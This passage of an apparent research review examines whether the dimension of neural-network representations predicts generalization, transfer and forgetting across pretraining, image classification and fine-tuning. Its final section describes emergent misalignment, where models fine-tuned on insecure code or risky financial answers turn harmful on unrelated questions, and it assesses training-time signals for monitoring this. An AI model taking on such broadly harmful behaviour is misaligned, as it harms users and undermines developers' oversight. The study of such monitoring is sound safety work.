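| Change in training | Rank of unembedding matrix | Rank of last-layer representations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises, mainly in small models | Hardly changes | Falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Rises at high weight decay | Depends on model size |
| Higher learning rate | Changes little | Inconsistent | Depends on model size |
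| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak instead of 0–1% | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| More training tokens | Rises | Inconsistent | Falls |

Weight decay has the opposite effect during grokking, where stronger weight decay goes with lower rank. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that frequent tokens repeatedly push the unembedding matrix in similar directions, and that weight decay keeps those directions from dominating. Larger batches similarly dilute the influence of frequent tokens. The effect of more training tokens is less clear because the runs with more tokens also used larger batches, ranging from 32 to 512 sequences.

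They also tested whether a collapse in rank harms small models. The smallest Pythia models get worse near the end of pretraining, which earlier research attributed to low rank in the unembedding matrix. In Pythia-14M, the loss rose just as the effective rank dropped sharply. An OLMo-style model with the same configuration, except for one difference in how its attention layers are arranged, showed neither change. A third model, trained with small batches on fewer tokens, had a much lower effective rank and no rise in loss. Low rank is therefore not enough to cause the deterioration, though an abrupt drop might still be a sign of it.

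Kulkarni and colleagues call effective rank "predictive but not deterministic" of performance and advise against stopping a run because rank is falling. The conflict they see with Li, Agrawal and colleagues comes partly from a misreading. Their background section links low rank to n-gram memorization and high rank to generalization, the reverse of the published result. The two studies also test different things, and a measure that fails to order finished models by performance can still track a change within one run.

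### Grammar that generalizes late

To find delayed generalization in pretraining, researchers need to separate test items that a model has effectively trained on from those it has not. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They counted a pair as exposed if either of its critical phrases, here "this sketch" and "this sketches", occurred word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise.

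They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens. In the 60-million-weight model, they studied five grammatical patterns in detail. Accuracy reached 80% on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps earlier than on unexposed pairs. When they instead divided the pairs at random into groups of the same sizes, lags this long were rare.

These five patterns come from the 67 in BLiMP, and the last step of the selection required a statistically significant lag, so the study shows that such delays occur but not how common they are. Exposure may not cause the delays. Phrases that occur in the training text tend to contain words that are more common, which a model learns sooner, and the random groups do not control for this. A phrase also counted as exposed even if it first appeared near the end of the run, after accuracy had risen.

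Muckatira and colleagues then looked for internal changes. One signal was code length, the number of bits needed to encode a phrase using the model's predictions:

$$L = -\sum_i \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

A phrase that the model gives a probability of 1/1,024 has a code length of 10 bits. For most of the patterns, the models compressed the data as they generalized, in the sense that the code length of unexposed grammatical phrases fell substantially before accuracy on unexposed pairs reached 80% and changed little afterwards.

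Dimension, by contrast, increased. For each pair of sentences, Muckatira and colleagues subtracted the last-layer representation of the ungrammatical sentence from that of the grammatical one. The effective rank of these differences was higher after generalization than at step 100 for all five patterns. A model can thus need fewer bits to describe the data while using more directions to represent a grammatical distinction.

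This does not directly contradict the three phases. The differences isolate grammar, whereas RankMe covers all the variation among representations. The runs were also short, so they may have ended before any compression phase could begin. But the result shows that a grammatical ability can start to generalize without a fall in the dimension of the representations most relevant to it.

### Expert pathways as a signal

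Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalization in OLMoE, a much larger model with 7 billion weights. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. An input's pathway is the sequence of experts it mainly uses from layer to layer.

They counted a training passage as memorized once its loss had dropped below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 of its final value. They then grouped test questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them correctly, and matched each group with training passages on similar subjects. Accuracy on each group jumped well after the loss on the matching passages had levelled off. The delay was longer for groups of passages that the model memorized later.

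The grouping partly creates these jumps. Questions selected because the model begins to answer them correctly at a certain checkpoint will show a jump in average accuracy at that checkpoint, even if overall accuracy improves smoothly. Low loss is also weak evidence of memorization here, because a model that is trained on most passages once may have low loss on a passage before training on it, as Li, Fan and Zhou acknowledge.

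The first signal is pathway distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one input's pathway into another's. Early in pretraining, most inputs had nearly the same pathway. The pathways diverged as training went on, then became more similar again among passages from the same domain. Distances between mathematics and code did not decline in this way, and in the last layer they rose. The sequence resembles the collapse, expansion and compression of RankMe. Pathway distance also has the same drawback as a signal, because a low value can come from a barely trained model or from a capable one.

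The second signal, pathway consistency, measures how similar an input's chosen experts are from one layer to the next. Both signals correlated strongly with test accuracy in all four domains, at −0.93 to −0.98 for distance and 0.92 to 0.99 for consistency. Training loss correlated much more weakly or inconsistently. But the study used only ten checkpoints and computed the correlations only on those after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Almost any quantity with a steady trend would correlate strongly with accuracy over so few points. Choosing these checkpoints also required test results, so the analysis does not show that the signals could replace a test.

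Li, Fan and Zhou connect their signals to dimension through a bound on the error on new examples. The bound depends on

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{h_i}{h_i + \lambda}$$

where the $h_i$ are the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between inputs, and $\lambda$ is the strength of regularization. Eigenvalues far above $\lambda$ count as nearly 1 and those far below as nearly 0. Inputs count as similar if they use the same experts and those experts treat them alike. In a small model with randomly chosen routes, larger pathway distances went with a higher effective dimension. The proof assumes that the routes stay fixed while the experts learn, however, whereas the finding it should explain is a change in the routes.

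Another problem with the accuracy measurements is that Li, Fan and Zhou briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it. Muckatira and colleagues object that the delays may therefore not come from pretraining alone. Doubling the size of the fine-tuning update hardly changed the correlations in one domain, but this does not show what the checkpoints could do without fine-tuning.

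### Calling a phase during a run

Phases in a RankMe curve are easier to identify after a run has ended than during it, when a fall may be the start of a long compression phase or only a temporary dip. Li, Agrawal and colleagues saw signs of further expansion and compression late in the training of OLMo-2 7B, so the first compression phase may not be the last. The memorization scores come only from Pythia, so they do not show whether n-gram matching rose again during OLMo-2's later expansion.

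*Logic Before Language* (2026) observed a pattern consistent with expansion and compression in its pretraining runs, but the timing and size of the change varied across layers. Two layers of the same model could therefore appear to be in different phases at the same checkpoint. The study also trained some models on formal logical derivations before ordinary text, and these models had a much lower RankMe than the baseline during the middle and later stages of language training. A RankMe value typical of late training in one model may appear much earlier in another, so a fixed threshold is unlikely to work for both.

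The training schedule could also cause false alarms. The initial collapse coincides with the rise in the learning rate, and the final learning rate affected the rank of the representations in Kulkarni and colleagues' models. Changing the schedule or data mixture partway through a run could shift RankMe for reasons unrelated to generalization.

None of these studies sets an alarm rule in advance and tests it on new runs. Measuring RankMe takes little enough compute to make such a test practical, since about 10,000 sequences per checkpoint are sufficient. Negative controls are harder to find, because a language model trained on real text will always generalize to some extent. A forecast would therefore have to be about a particular ability, such as subject–verb agreement, and the controls would be runs on text from which the model could not learn it.

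## When too much compression predicts failure on new data

An image classifier can ignore any information that does not help distinguish its training classes. This may not hurt its performance on new images of those classes, but it can leave too little information to recognize other classes. Low-dimensional representations have been associated with better performance in some experiments and worse performance in others, depending largely on what information the new data require.

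### Familiar classes

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues cite 2019 work by Alessio Ansuini and colleagues, who found that image classifiers with a lower intrinsic dimension in the last layer tended to have higher test accuracy. Brown and colleagues later trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with varying amounts of weight decay or dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen activations during training. Increasing either one lowered the last-layer dimension but improved validation accuracy only up to a point. Soon past the best setting, accuracy dropped quickly, and so did the peak dimension, the highest dimension in any layer, which these networks reached after their first block of layers. The drop was clearest on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

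Brown and colleagues suggest that heavy regularization stops the early layers from extracting the varied features that later layers need. The last-layer dimension kept falling whether accuracy was rising or dropping, so it could not show by itself when compression had gone too far. The ratio of the peak dimension to the last-layer dimension was more informative, and higher ratios went with better accuracy. For example, a network whose dimension peaks at 60 and ends at 10 has a ratio of 6, while one that peaks at 20 and ends at 8 has a ratio of only 2.5, despite its lower final dimension.

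Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar combination in 52 networks pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The more accurate networks tended to have a higher participation ratio in the last layer (correlation 0.50, or 0.67 after adjusting for the number of weights). Their participation ratio also tended to fall by a larger factor from the first layer to the last (correlation −0.65 between accuracy and the logarithm of the last layer's value divided by the first's). Both can be true if the accurate networks start much higher. For instance, a network that goes from 200 to 20 falls by a factor of 10, while one that goes from 40 to 10 falls by a factor of 4 but ends lower.

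For text, the correlation had the opposite sign. Yadav fine-tuned eight language models to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the models with a lower participation ratio in the last layer were more accurate (correlation −0.96). The number of classes may explain the difference. The centres of two classes lie on a line, so one direction is enough to separate them, while the centres of ImageNet's 1,000 classes can span up to 999 directions. The best text model had a participation ratio of 1.27 and the worst 4.43. A value of 4 is therefore more than a two-class task needs, but would be very low for ImageNet.

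Even with the classes held fixed, the participation ratio does not reliably rank networks by accuracy. In one of Yadav's CIFAR-10 experiments, a ResNet-18 with a participation ratio of 4.1 reached 94.4% accuracy, while a ResNet-18 in another experiment had a ratio of 9.8 and reached only 86.8%.

### Neural collapse and the tunnel effect

A classifier's last hidden layer often approaches a state called neural collapse when training continues long after the classifier has fitted its training data. Vardan Papyan and colleagues described this state in 2020. The representations of each class shrink towards a single point, and the distances between class centres become more equal. With ten classes, the centres span nine dimensions.

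Yadav studied the 512 activations in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Keeping only the nine directions with the most variance lowered accuracy by at most 0.15 percentage points, but keeping eight lowered it by about 3 points. This suggests that nine directions are enough to classify the original images. Yadav concludes that most of the other directions are noise and can safely be removed.

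That conclusion holds for the ten classes in the test. A direction along which cats differ from one another does not help separate cats from dogs, but a later classifier may need it to separate Siamese cats from Persians. If all cats have collapsed to one point, no classifier that uses this layer can tell them apart.

The tunnel effect is a related loss of information across the layers of one network. Wojciech Masarczyk and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the early layers of a deep classifier build features that already separate the classes, and that the later layers, called the tunnel, mostly compress those features. A linear probe's accuracy on images from other data sets drops in these later layers. According to Chou and colleagues' summary, numerical rank, which is the number of directions whose variance is at least a thousandth of the largest, falls along with the accuracy. An earlier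 layer can therefore be a better starting point for a new task than the last layer.

Collapse does not always hurt performance on new classes. Tomer Galanti and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can extend to classes the network has never seen, if the network was trained on many classes with many examples of each. A plausible reason is that separating many classes takes a wide range of features, and some combination of them will often fit a new class. Training on only ten classes gives much less assurance that the features will fit a new one.

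### Equal accuracy, unequal transfer

Research on the tunnel effect mainly compares layers within a network and doesn't show which of several finished networks will do best on new classes. To study that question, Chou and colleagues trained five families of image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They used two training algorithms and trained 48 networks per architecture with each, combining four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. Every network exceeded 99% accuracy on the training images and reached between 88% and 95% on the test images.

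They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its last hidden layer to classify CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10. In some experiments, they instead used ImageNet photographs shrunk to the same size. The probe replaces the original readout, which has no outputs for the new classes.

Networks with nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 could differ greatly in how well they transferred to new classes. Three measures computed on CIFAR-10 alone predicted these differences: the participation ratio within each class, the effective dimension and the utility. Networks with lower values tended to be less accurate on the new classes. This held across architectures, network sizes and both training algorithms, and also when the researchers computed the measures on training images. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set correlated only weakly and inconsistently with transfer. Numerical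 rank predicted transfer well in most settings but failed in a few, such as VGG-19 with one of the two algorithms.

Chou and colleagues interpret low effective dimension and utility as overspecialization, in which a network relies on a few features that suit its training classes. They connect this to shortcut learning, as when a network recognizes cows by the grass behind them and then misses a cow on a beach. Their experiments do not test that connection directly. A network could represent its ten classes without shortcuts and still lack the details needed for another hundred classes.

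Learning rate and weight decay could also affect dimension and transfer separately, which complicates the result. When Kulkarni and colleagues adjusted for such settings in small language models, most of the correlation between effective rank and loss disappeared. Chou and colleagues report simple correlations across their settings, so their results support dimension as a predictor of transfer but not as a cause of it.

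The pattern did not extend to corrupted images. Chou and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10 images altered by noise, fog, changes in brightness and other corruptions. The classes stay the same in this test, so each network keeps its own readout. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not in every case, and the relation to geometry varied with the type of corruption. A possible explanation is that classifying a corrupted picture of a cat requires the same distinctions as classifying a clean one. The network needs to detect its existing features despite the corruption, and extra features that separate one cat from another may not help.

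### Choosing between ImageNet networks

Chou and colleagues next tried their measures on networks that other people had trained. They took 20 architectures from PyTorch, each available with an older set of weights and a newer set that is more accurate on ImageNet. For each set, they trained linear probes on nine other image datasets, including ones of flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

The rule predicted that one set of weights would transfer better than the other if it had both a higher effective dimension and a higher utility on ImageNet, and if each difference exceeded the sum of the two standard errors. Otherwise, the rule made no prediction.

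The rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. These come from 14 architectures and nine data sets, although the paper's text refers to 15 architectures. Four of the 14 show the range of outcomes:

| Architecture | Effective dimension, older / newer | ImageNet accuracy, older / newer | Data sets on which the older weights did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet-Y 1.6GF | 11.06 / 8.60 | 77.95% / 80.88% | 8 of 9 |
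| ResNet-152 | 9.48 / 9.14 | 78.31% / 82.28% | 7 of 9 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 9.19 / 10.59 | 78.47% / 81.60% | 1 of 9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 9.89 / 8.32 | 85.71% / 88.55% | 1 of 9, with one tie |

Some of the losses were large. The newer RegNet-Y 1.6GF weights gained about 3 percentage points on ImageNet but fell 17 points on aircraft, from 42.75% to 25.86%.

Chou and colleagues report that choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37.22% of the time. That figure matches 67 of the 180 comparisons across all 20 architectures, and it cannot be a share of the 126 where the geometric rule made a prediction. In those 126, the newer weights did better in 40, or 32%.

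Always choosing the older weights is a tougher baseline. It would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%), only seven fewer than the geometric rule. The whole difference comes from Wide ResNet-50, the only architecture for which the rule favoured the newer weights. The test therefore shows clearly that higher ImageNet accuracy can go with worse transfer. It is much weaker evidence that geometry can identify the better network in each pair, because a change in training methods between the two releases could have lowered both dimension and transfer in most architectures.

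The rule may still have been useful for identifying when to give no verdict. If the 37.22% covers all 180 comparisons, the newer weights won 27 of the 54 where the rule gave no verdict, so neither set of weights was better overall in those cases.

The rule failed most clearly on two large vision transformers, where it was right in only five of 18 comparisons. ImageNet training had adjusted only a linear classifier in the older version of each transformer, but the whole network in the newer one. The newer versions had a lower effective dimension, yet the larger two did better on most of the other data sets. Other geometric measures, including the participation ratio and a measure of neural collapse, were right in 62% to 76% of their comparisons, so the result does not depend specifically on effective dimension and utility.

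These comparisons all use frozen features. When Chou and colleagues instead fine-tuned whole networks on flowers or cars, the older and newer weights ended at similar accuracy, although the older ones sometimes improved faster at first. So with enough training on the new task, a network can recover much of what its frozen features lack.

### How many directions a new task needs

Discarding directions can help as well as hurt, because a probe with fewer inputs needs fewer labelled examples. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) analyse this trade-off in *Optimal Representation Size*, using a simple two-stage model. The first stage keeps the $m$ directions of greatest variance in unlabelled data. The second stage fits a linear regression for a new task to $n$ labelled examples, using only those $m$ directions.

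Their formula becomes short if the inputs of the new task vary equally in all directions and $m$ is smaller than $n$. The error beyond the unavoidable noise is then approximately

$$E \approx D + \frac{m}{n-m}\,(D + \sigma^2)$$

where $D$ is the share of the task that depends on discarded directions, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels, relative to the strength of the task. The first term is the part of the task that the regression cannot learn because the information is missing. The second is the error from estimating $m$ coefficients with limited, noisy data. The table sets $\sigma^2$ to 1.

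| Directions kept | Share of the task discarded | Error with 100 labels | Error with 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1 | Half | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 50 | None | 1.00 | 0.05 |

If the task depends only on the strongest direction, keeping just that direction is best regardless of the number of labeled examples. If half of the task depends on the next 49 directions, keeping only the strongest gives about half the error of keeping all 50 when there are 100 labeled examples, but about ten times the error when there are 1,000.

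The full theory also covers pretraining on limited data, where the first stage estimates the important directions poorly and keeping all directions is safer. Strong compression works best when unlabelled data are plentiful but labels are few. Compression helps in a wider range of cases when the labels are noisier or the task more closely matches the strongest directions.

Njaradi and colleagues found some of the same behaviour in Pythia language models. They trained linear probes to classify sentence sentiment, using different numbers of directions from each checkpoint's representations. With 2,000 labelled sentences, probes on later checkpoints did best with fewer directions. When there were more labels, accuracy kept improving as directions were added. The best number of directions was also high with only about 100 labels, which they attribute to a weak match between sentiment and the strongest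 directions.

After pretraining, the researchers chose how many directions to use, so these experiments do not show whether a fall in dimension during training helps. But the theory fits the CIFAR-10 experiments of Chou and colleagues. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 labelled training images, far more than the layer has activations, so a probe can use many directions and loses accuracy mainly because information is missing. With only a few labels per class, the more compressed networks might have done better.

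### Low dimension that survives a shift

Compression can help under a distribution shift when the new data depend on the same few factors as the old. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied networks that predict the next step of a changing system. Three numbers describe the state of each system at any moment. The researchers used a random rotation to turn these three numbers into ten, added noise, and trained a network on three systems under many rotations. They then tested it on new rotations of those systems and on three systems it was not trained on.

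The network has 500 neurons with fixed random connections, followed by a trainable linear layer, called the bottleneck, and a linear readout. It predicted both the new rotations and the new systems. A version without the bottleneck fitted the training data but failed to predict either. The bottleneck's representations occupied about three directions, which was enough for the new systems because their states are also three-dimensional.

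This evidence for compression is weaker than it looks. Predictions were best when the bottleneck had ten units, the same number as the input, and got worse with fewer. The network learned a low-dimensional representation without a narrow layer forcing it to. Removing the bottleneck also removes the only layer that gradient descent trains, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. The abstract calls the bottleneck "necessary" for this kind of generalization, but the discussion leaves open whether a network could achieve it without a compressed representation.

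Low dimension should therefore help, or at least not hurt, when the new task needs only features that the network has kept, especially if labels are scarce. It should hurt when the task needs features that the network has discarded and there are enough labels to use them. Applying this rule requires some knowledge of the new task, because measurements on the original data can show that a network has kept few directions, but not whether those directions include the features the new task needs.

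### The same dimension with different content

The content of a representation can matter much more than its dimension. Yang and Park (*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, 2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as arbitrary codes, so a network had to learn their positions from the statements. The runs differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data.

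Yang and Park then fine-tuned every network to compute the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning data, all four cities came from the Americas or all four came from the rest of the world. The test questions mixed cities from the two groups. The networks had finished pretraining with losses within 5% of one another, but their best accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Most did well on new questions of the kind used in fine-tuning, with a median accuracy of 89%, so accuracy on those questions did not show which networks would generalize to the mixed ones.

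Two measures of dimension, the participation ratio and effective rank of the pretrained representations, also barely predicted mixed-group accuracy. Their correlations with it, like those of the study's other geometric summaries, were no stronger than 0.16 in either direction. A linear probe for the answer itself had a correlation of 0.32, which rose to 0.64 when Yang and Park restricted how fast the representations could change during fine-tuning. Unlike the dimension measures, the probe requires knowing the new task and having labelled examples of it.

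An intervention by Yang and Park shows why counting directions was not enough. They gave the network each city's true coordinates throughout pretraining and fine-tuning, which raised accuracy on mixed questions from 17% to 90%. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities as a control, accuracy stayed at 17%. The true and shuffled coordinates are the same set of points assigned to different cities, so any dimension measure computed on them gives the same value.

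Chou and colleagues may have found a stronger relation because their networks all started from ten broad classes and differed in how much further detail they kept. In the city experiment, every network had to represent positions, and the question was whether it had placed the two groups on a shared map. Two separate maps could easily use as many directions as a shared one.

### High dimension without learning

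Preferring networks with higher dimension can also fail. Chou and colleagues point out that networks with random, untrained weights have very high dimension within classes and generalize poorly. Such a network spreads the images of each class over many directions, but most of this variation doesn't help separate the classes. Their rule therefore applies only to networks that have already learned the original task about equally well.

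Noise has a similar effect. Yadav added random noise to the last hidden layer of a trained ResNet-18, which raised the layer's participation ratio from 9.8 to 229 and lowered the network's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Yadav takes this as evidence that the change in dimension causes the loss of accuracy. But noise also obscures the information in the activations, which would lower accuracy even if the dimension stayed the same.

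Dimension might therefore fall for two reasons in turn over a single training run. At first the network would lose random variation and gain useful features, and transfer would improve. Later it might discard details that its training classes do not need, and transfer would get worse. Training accuracy could help to tell these periods apart, since a network that still makes many errors on its training classes is unlikely to have specialized too far. But it would not show when further compression becomes harmful.

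Chou and colleagues compared networks after 200 passes through the data, so their correlations do not show that any one network went through these two periods. To test this, one would need to train probes for new classes at successive checkpoints of a single run. If the probes' accuracy peaked and then declined while dimension kept falling and test accuracy on the original classes held steady, the later fall in dimension would suggest that features had been lost.

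## Geometry during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers train a language model further to follow instructions or do a particular task well. These later stages use different data and often a different loss, so the expansion and compression seen in pretraining won't necessarily continue. Researchers have also seen models develop unwanted behaviour during these stages. The internal signals that best tracked this behaviour measured where representations lay along a chosen direction, or how far they had moved, rather than how many dimensions they used.

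### Rank across the stages of post-training

Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured RankMe throughout the post-training of Tülu-3.1-8B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers to instructions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates its own answers and receives a reward when a program confirms they are correct. RankMe rose steadily during the first two stages and fell steadily during RLVR.

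They measured how the model's behaviour changed during RLVR using pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. On AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model's pass@16 was higher after 2,400 steps of RLVR than before it, but its pass@256 was lower.

Suppose a model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 1%. Its average pass@16 is 35% and its average pass@256 is 96%, because it usually solves even the harder problem within 256 attempts. If training raises the first rate to 50% and lowers the second to zero, both averages become 50%, because the model almost always solves the first problem within 16 attempts and never solves the second. A result like the one on AMC-23 therefore suggests that RLVR concentrated the model's answers on solutions it could already produce. This helps a user who wants one answer, but the model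 can solve fewer problems than before, which is not what we would expect from broader generalization.

This narrowing and the fall in RankMe occurred in the same run, but they are only loosely linked, and either could have occurred without the other. Li, Agrawal and colleagues computed RankMe on web text, not on the model's solutions to mathematics problems. Each prompt also has a single last-token representation however many answers the model samples, so the variety of those answers depends on the output probabilities and not directly on the spread of representations across prompts.

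Li, Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the rise in RankMe during supervised fine-tuning reflects memorized instructions, which would make the model less robust on other data. To test this, they took checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-2 1B and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a set of dialogues with human preferences. Later checkpoints ended with a lower loss on Anthropic-HH but a higher loss on AlpacaFarm, a different set of instructions. RankMe was also higher in the later checkpoints. But the experiment varied the length of pretraining, not the rise in rank during fine-tuning. Longer pretraining could make a model fragile for other reasons, and the researchers cite evidence that it makes models too sensitive to changes in their weights.

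### Local dimension on familiar and unfamiliar text

In *Less is More*, Ruppik and colleagues (2025) measured dimension on both the fine-tuning data and unrelated text. They took the last-layer representations of up to 60,000 tokens, applied TwoNN to each token's 128 nearest neighbours, and averaged the results. Their first model was RoBERTa-base, which learns by filling in hidden words. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues between people on topics such as travel bookings.

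The mean local dimension of MultiWOZ text dropped by 1.19 standard deviations. It changed by only 0.08 and 0.1 standard deviations on Reddit comments and Wikipedia articles, which were not part of the fine-tuning, so a monitor that used only unrelated text would have missed the change. The drop was about the same on MultiWOZ dialogues that the model had trained on and on ones it had not seen. It therefore indicates that the model had adapted to this kind of text, but not whether it had memorized particular dialogues.

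In a second experiment, a BERT model learned to classify utterances from EmoWOZ, another dialogue dataset, into seven emotions. Local dimension fell from 9.94 to 7.25 in the first pass through the data, then rose to about 8 over the remaining passes. Validation loss rose strongly after the first pass, so the minimum in local dimension came at about the right time to warn of overfitting.

Whether training should have stopped there depends on how much rare emotions matter. Ruppik and colleagues also reported F1 scores, which combine the share of an emotion's cases that the model finds with the share of its guesses of that emotion that are right. The average that weights all emotions equally kept improving until about the third pass, while the average weighted by frequency declined from the end of the second. The model was still getting better at rare emotions after dimension had begun to rise,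 possibly by memorizing rare cases.

In a third experiment, the model tracked what a user wanted during a MultiWOZ dialogue. Validation loss reached its minimum after 7,500 batches, but the share of dialogue turns with an entirely correct record of the user's goals kept rising until about 25,000 batches. Local dimension fell over the same period and then levelled off. Here local dimension was a better guide than validation loss to when training had stopped helping, and measuring it required no labels.

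The measure also separated generalization from memorization in small transformers trained on addition modulo 197. Local dimension on the training pairs first rose in every configuration. It then dropped in the configurations that generalized but stayed high in the two that did not, which trained on only 10% or 15% of all pairs. Ruppik and colleagues describe the drop as predicting grokking, but it coincided with the start of the rise in validation accuracy, so it gave little or no advance warning.

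The fall in local dimension during fine-tuning is compatible with the rise in RankMe in Tülu, because the two results come from different measures, inputs and models.

### Losing rank while forgetting

Training on a very different kind of data can change representations of text far more than training on MultiWOZ did. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-0.6B to forecast numerical time series. They divided the range of possible values into 1,024 bins and treated each bin as a token, so the model could forecast the next value by predicting the next token. During training, they used eigenvalues to compute the effective rank of the representations in each of the model's 28 layers, then averaged over layers.

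| Model and input | Effective rank at the start | Effective rank at the end | Performance on that input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, time series | about 50 | about 27 | Forecasts improve |
| Pretrained, Wikipedia text | about 165 | about 25 | Perplexity rises |
| Random initial weights, time series | about 440 | about 10 within 500 steps | Forecasts improve, but stay worse than the pretrained model's |

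Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so its rise in the second row means the model was forgetting language. Effective rank therefore fell on one set of inputs as the model learned and on another as it forgot. The model trained from random weights had the lowest rank on time series but made worse forecasts than the pretrained one, so lower rank did not correspond to better forecasts between these two models either.

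Roger and colleagues attribute the collapse on text to the loss of directions that the model had used for language but did not need for forecasting. Their number encoding may also have contributed. The bins reused the first 1,024 entries in the model's vocabulary, so training could overwrite what the model had learned about the text tokens stored there.

On time series, the average over layers also hides a rise in effective rank in roughly layers 8 to 17. Effective rank fell in the earlier and later layers. Roger and colleagues interpret this pattern as the model reusing its middle layers for the new task. They tested only one pretrained model, so the affected layers and the size of the changes may differ in other models.

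Effective rank adds little as a warning of this kind of forgetting. A developer has to keep running the model on ordinary text to detect the collapse, and can compute perplexity from the same runs. Perplexity measures the loss of ability directly and needs no human labels.

### Rotations and gradient peaks in emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave harmfully on unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 for GPT-4o, which they had trained to write insecure code, and called it emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. For each open model and each of two random seeds, they trained one version on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the two completed 240 neutral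 sentence openings. The version trained on insecure code was significantly more misaligned with both seeds for only two of the 12 models, and with one seed for three more.

Misalignment came late in those runs. At the last checkpoint where Schreiber and Goldstein found no statistically significant difference between the two versions, the model had acquired, on average, 93% of its eventual skill at writing insecure code. This may overstate the delay a little, because a small difference can exist before it becomes significant. With one seed, the safe period for the largest model ended at step 8 of 40, so a warning would have had to come within a few steps.

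Two studies from 2025, both summarized in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026), suggested that measurements taken during training could warn of a change in a model's behaviour. Edward Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models of several families and sizes with a rank-1 adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a trainable matrix to some of them. The matrix is the product of one column and one row of numbers, so it can change a layer's output along only one direction. They found that this direction turned within a narrow window of training steps, near the point where misaligned behaviour appeared. Arnold and Lörch found that the gradient norm, the size of the slope that training follows, peaked well before the model's behaviour changed.

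The gradient peak may not be specific to misalignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Arnold and Lörch attributed only about 3% of the total change in behaviour to alignment and found that alignment deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. Harmless fine-tuning that changes a model's style might therefore produce a similar peak.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce the rotation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained the model on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. Training had three phases that alternated between risky and safe answers, starting with either kind. They used a rank-1 adapter in some runs and rank-32 adapters in others. To measure misalignment, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another language model score them.

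For the rotation, they followed Turner and colleagues' method. If $v_t$ is one of the adapter's two vectors at step $t$, the measure is the cosine of the angle between two differences:

$$\cos\left(v_{t+5}-v_t,\; v_{t-5}-v_t\right)$$

When the vector moves in a straight line, the differences point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. If the vector turns through a right angle at step $t$, the cosine is 0, and if it reverses direction, the cosine is 1.

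The cosine spiked at about step 200 of the first risky phase, but Rao and colleagues found no correlation between the spike and misalignment. The spike did not recur when they trained on risky answers again. In the later phases, the cosine oscillated whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient norm had no clear peak at the onset of misalignment either. However, they measured the spike in a rank-1 adapter and the misalignment rates in rank-32 runs, which weakens the comparison. They also tested only one model and relied mainly on one data set. The results show that developers cannot count on seeing a transition like the original one, but given these limits, they do not prove that the original was an artefact.

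Rao and colleagues also found that one of their results depended on an irrelevant property of the data, the length of the answers. At first, about 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, which then resisted a second attempt to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second attempt succeeded. An internal signal could be misleading in the same way if it responds to the length or style of the training answers.

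Neither the rotation nor the gradient norm measures dimension. A rank-1 adapter has rank 1 at every step after training begins to change the layer's output, so measuring its rank could not detect the rotation. The model's representations could still have gained or lost dimensions as the adapter rotated, but these results do not show whether they did.

### Persona vectors as monitors

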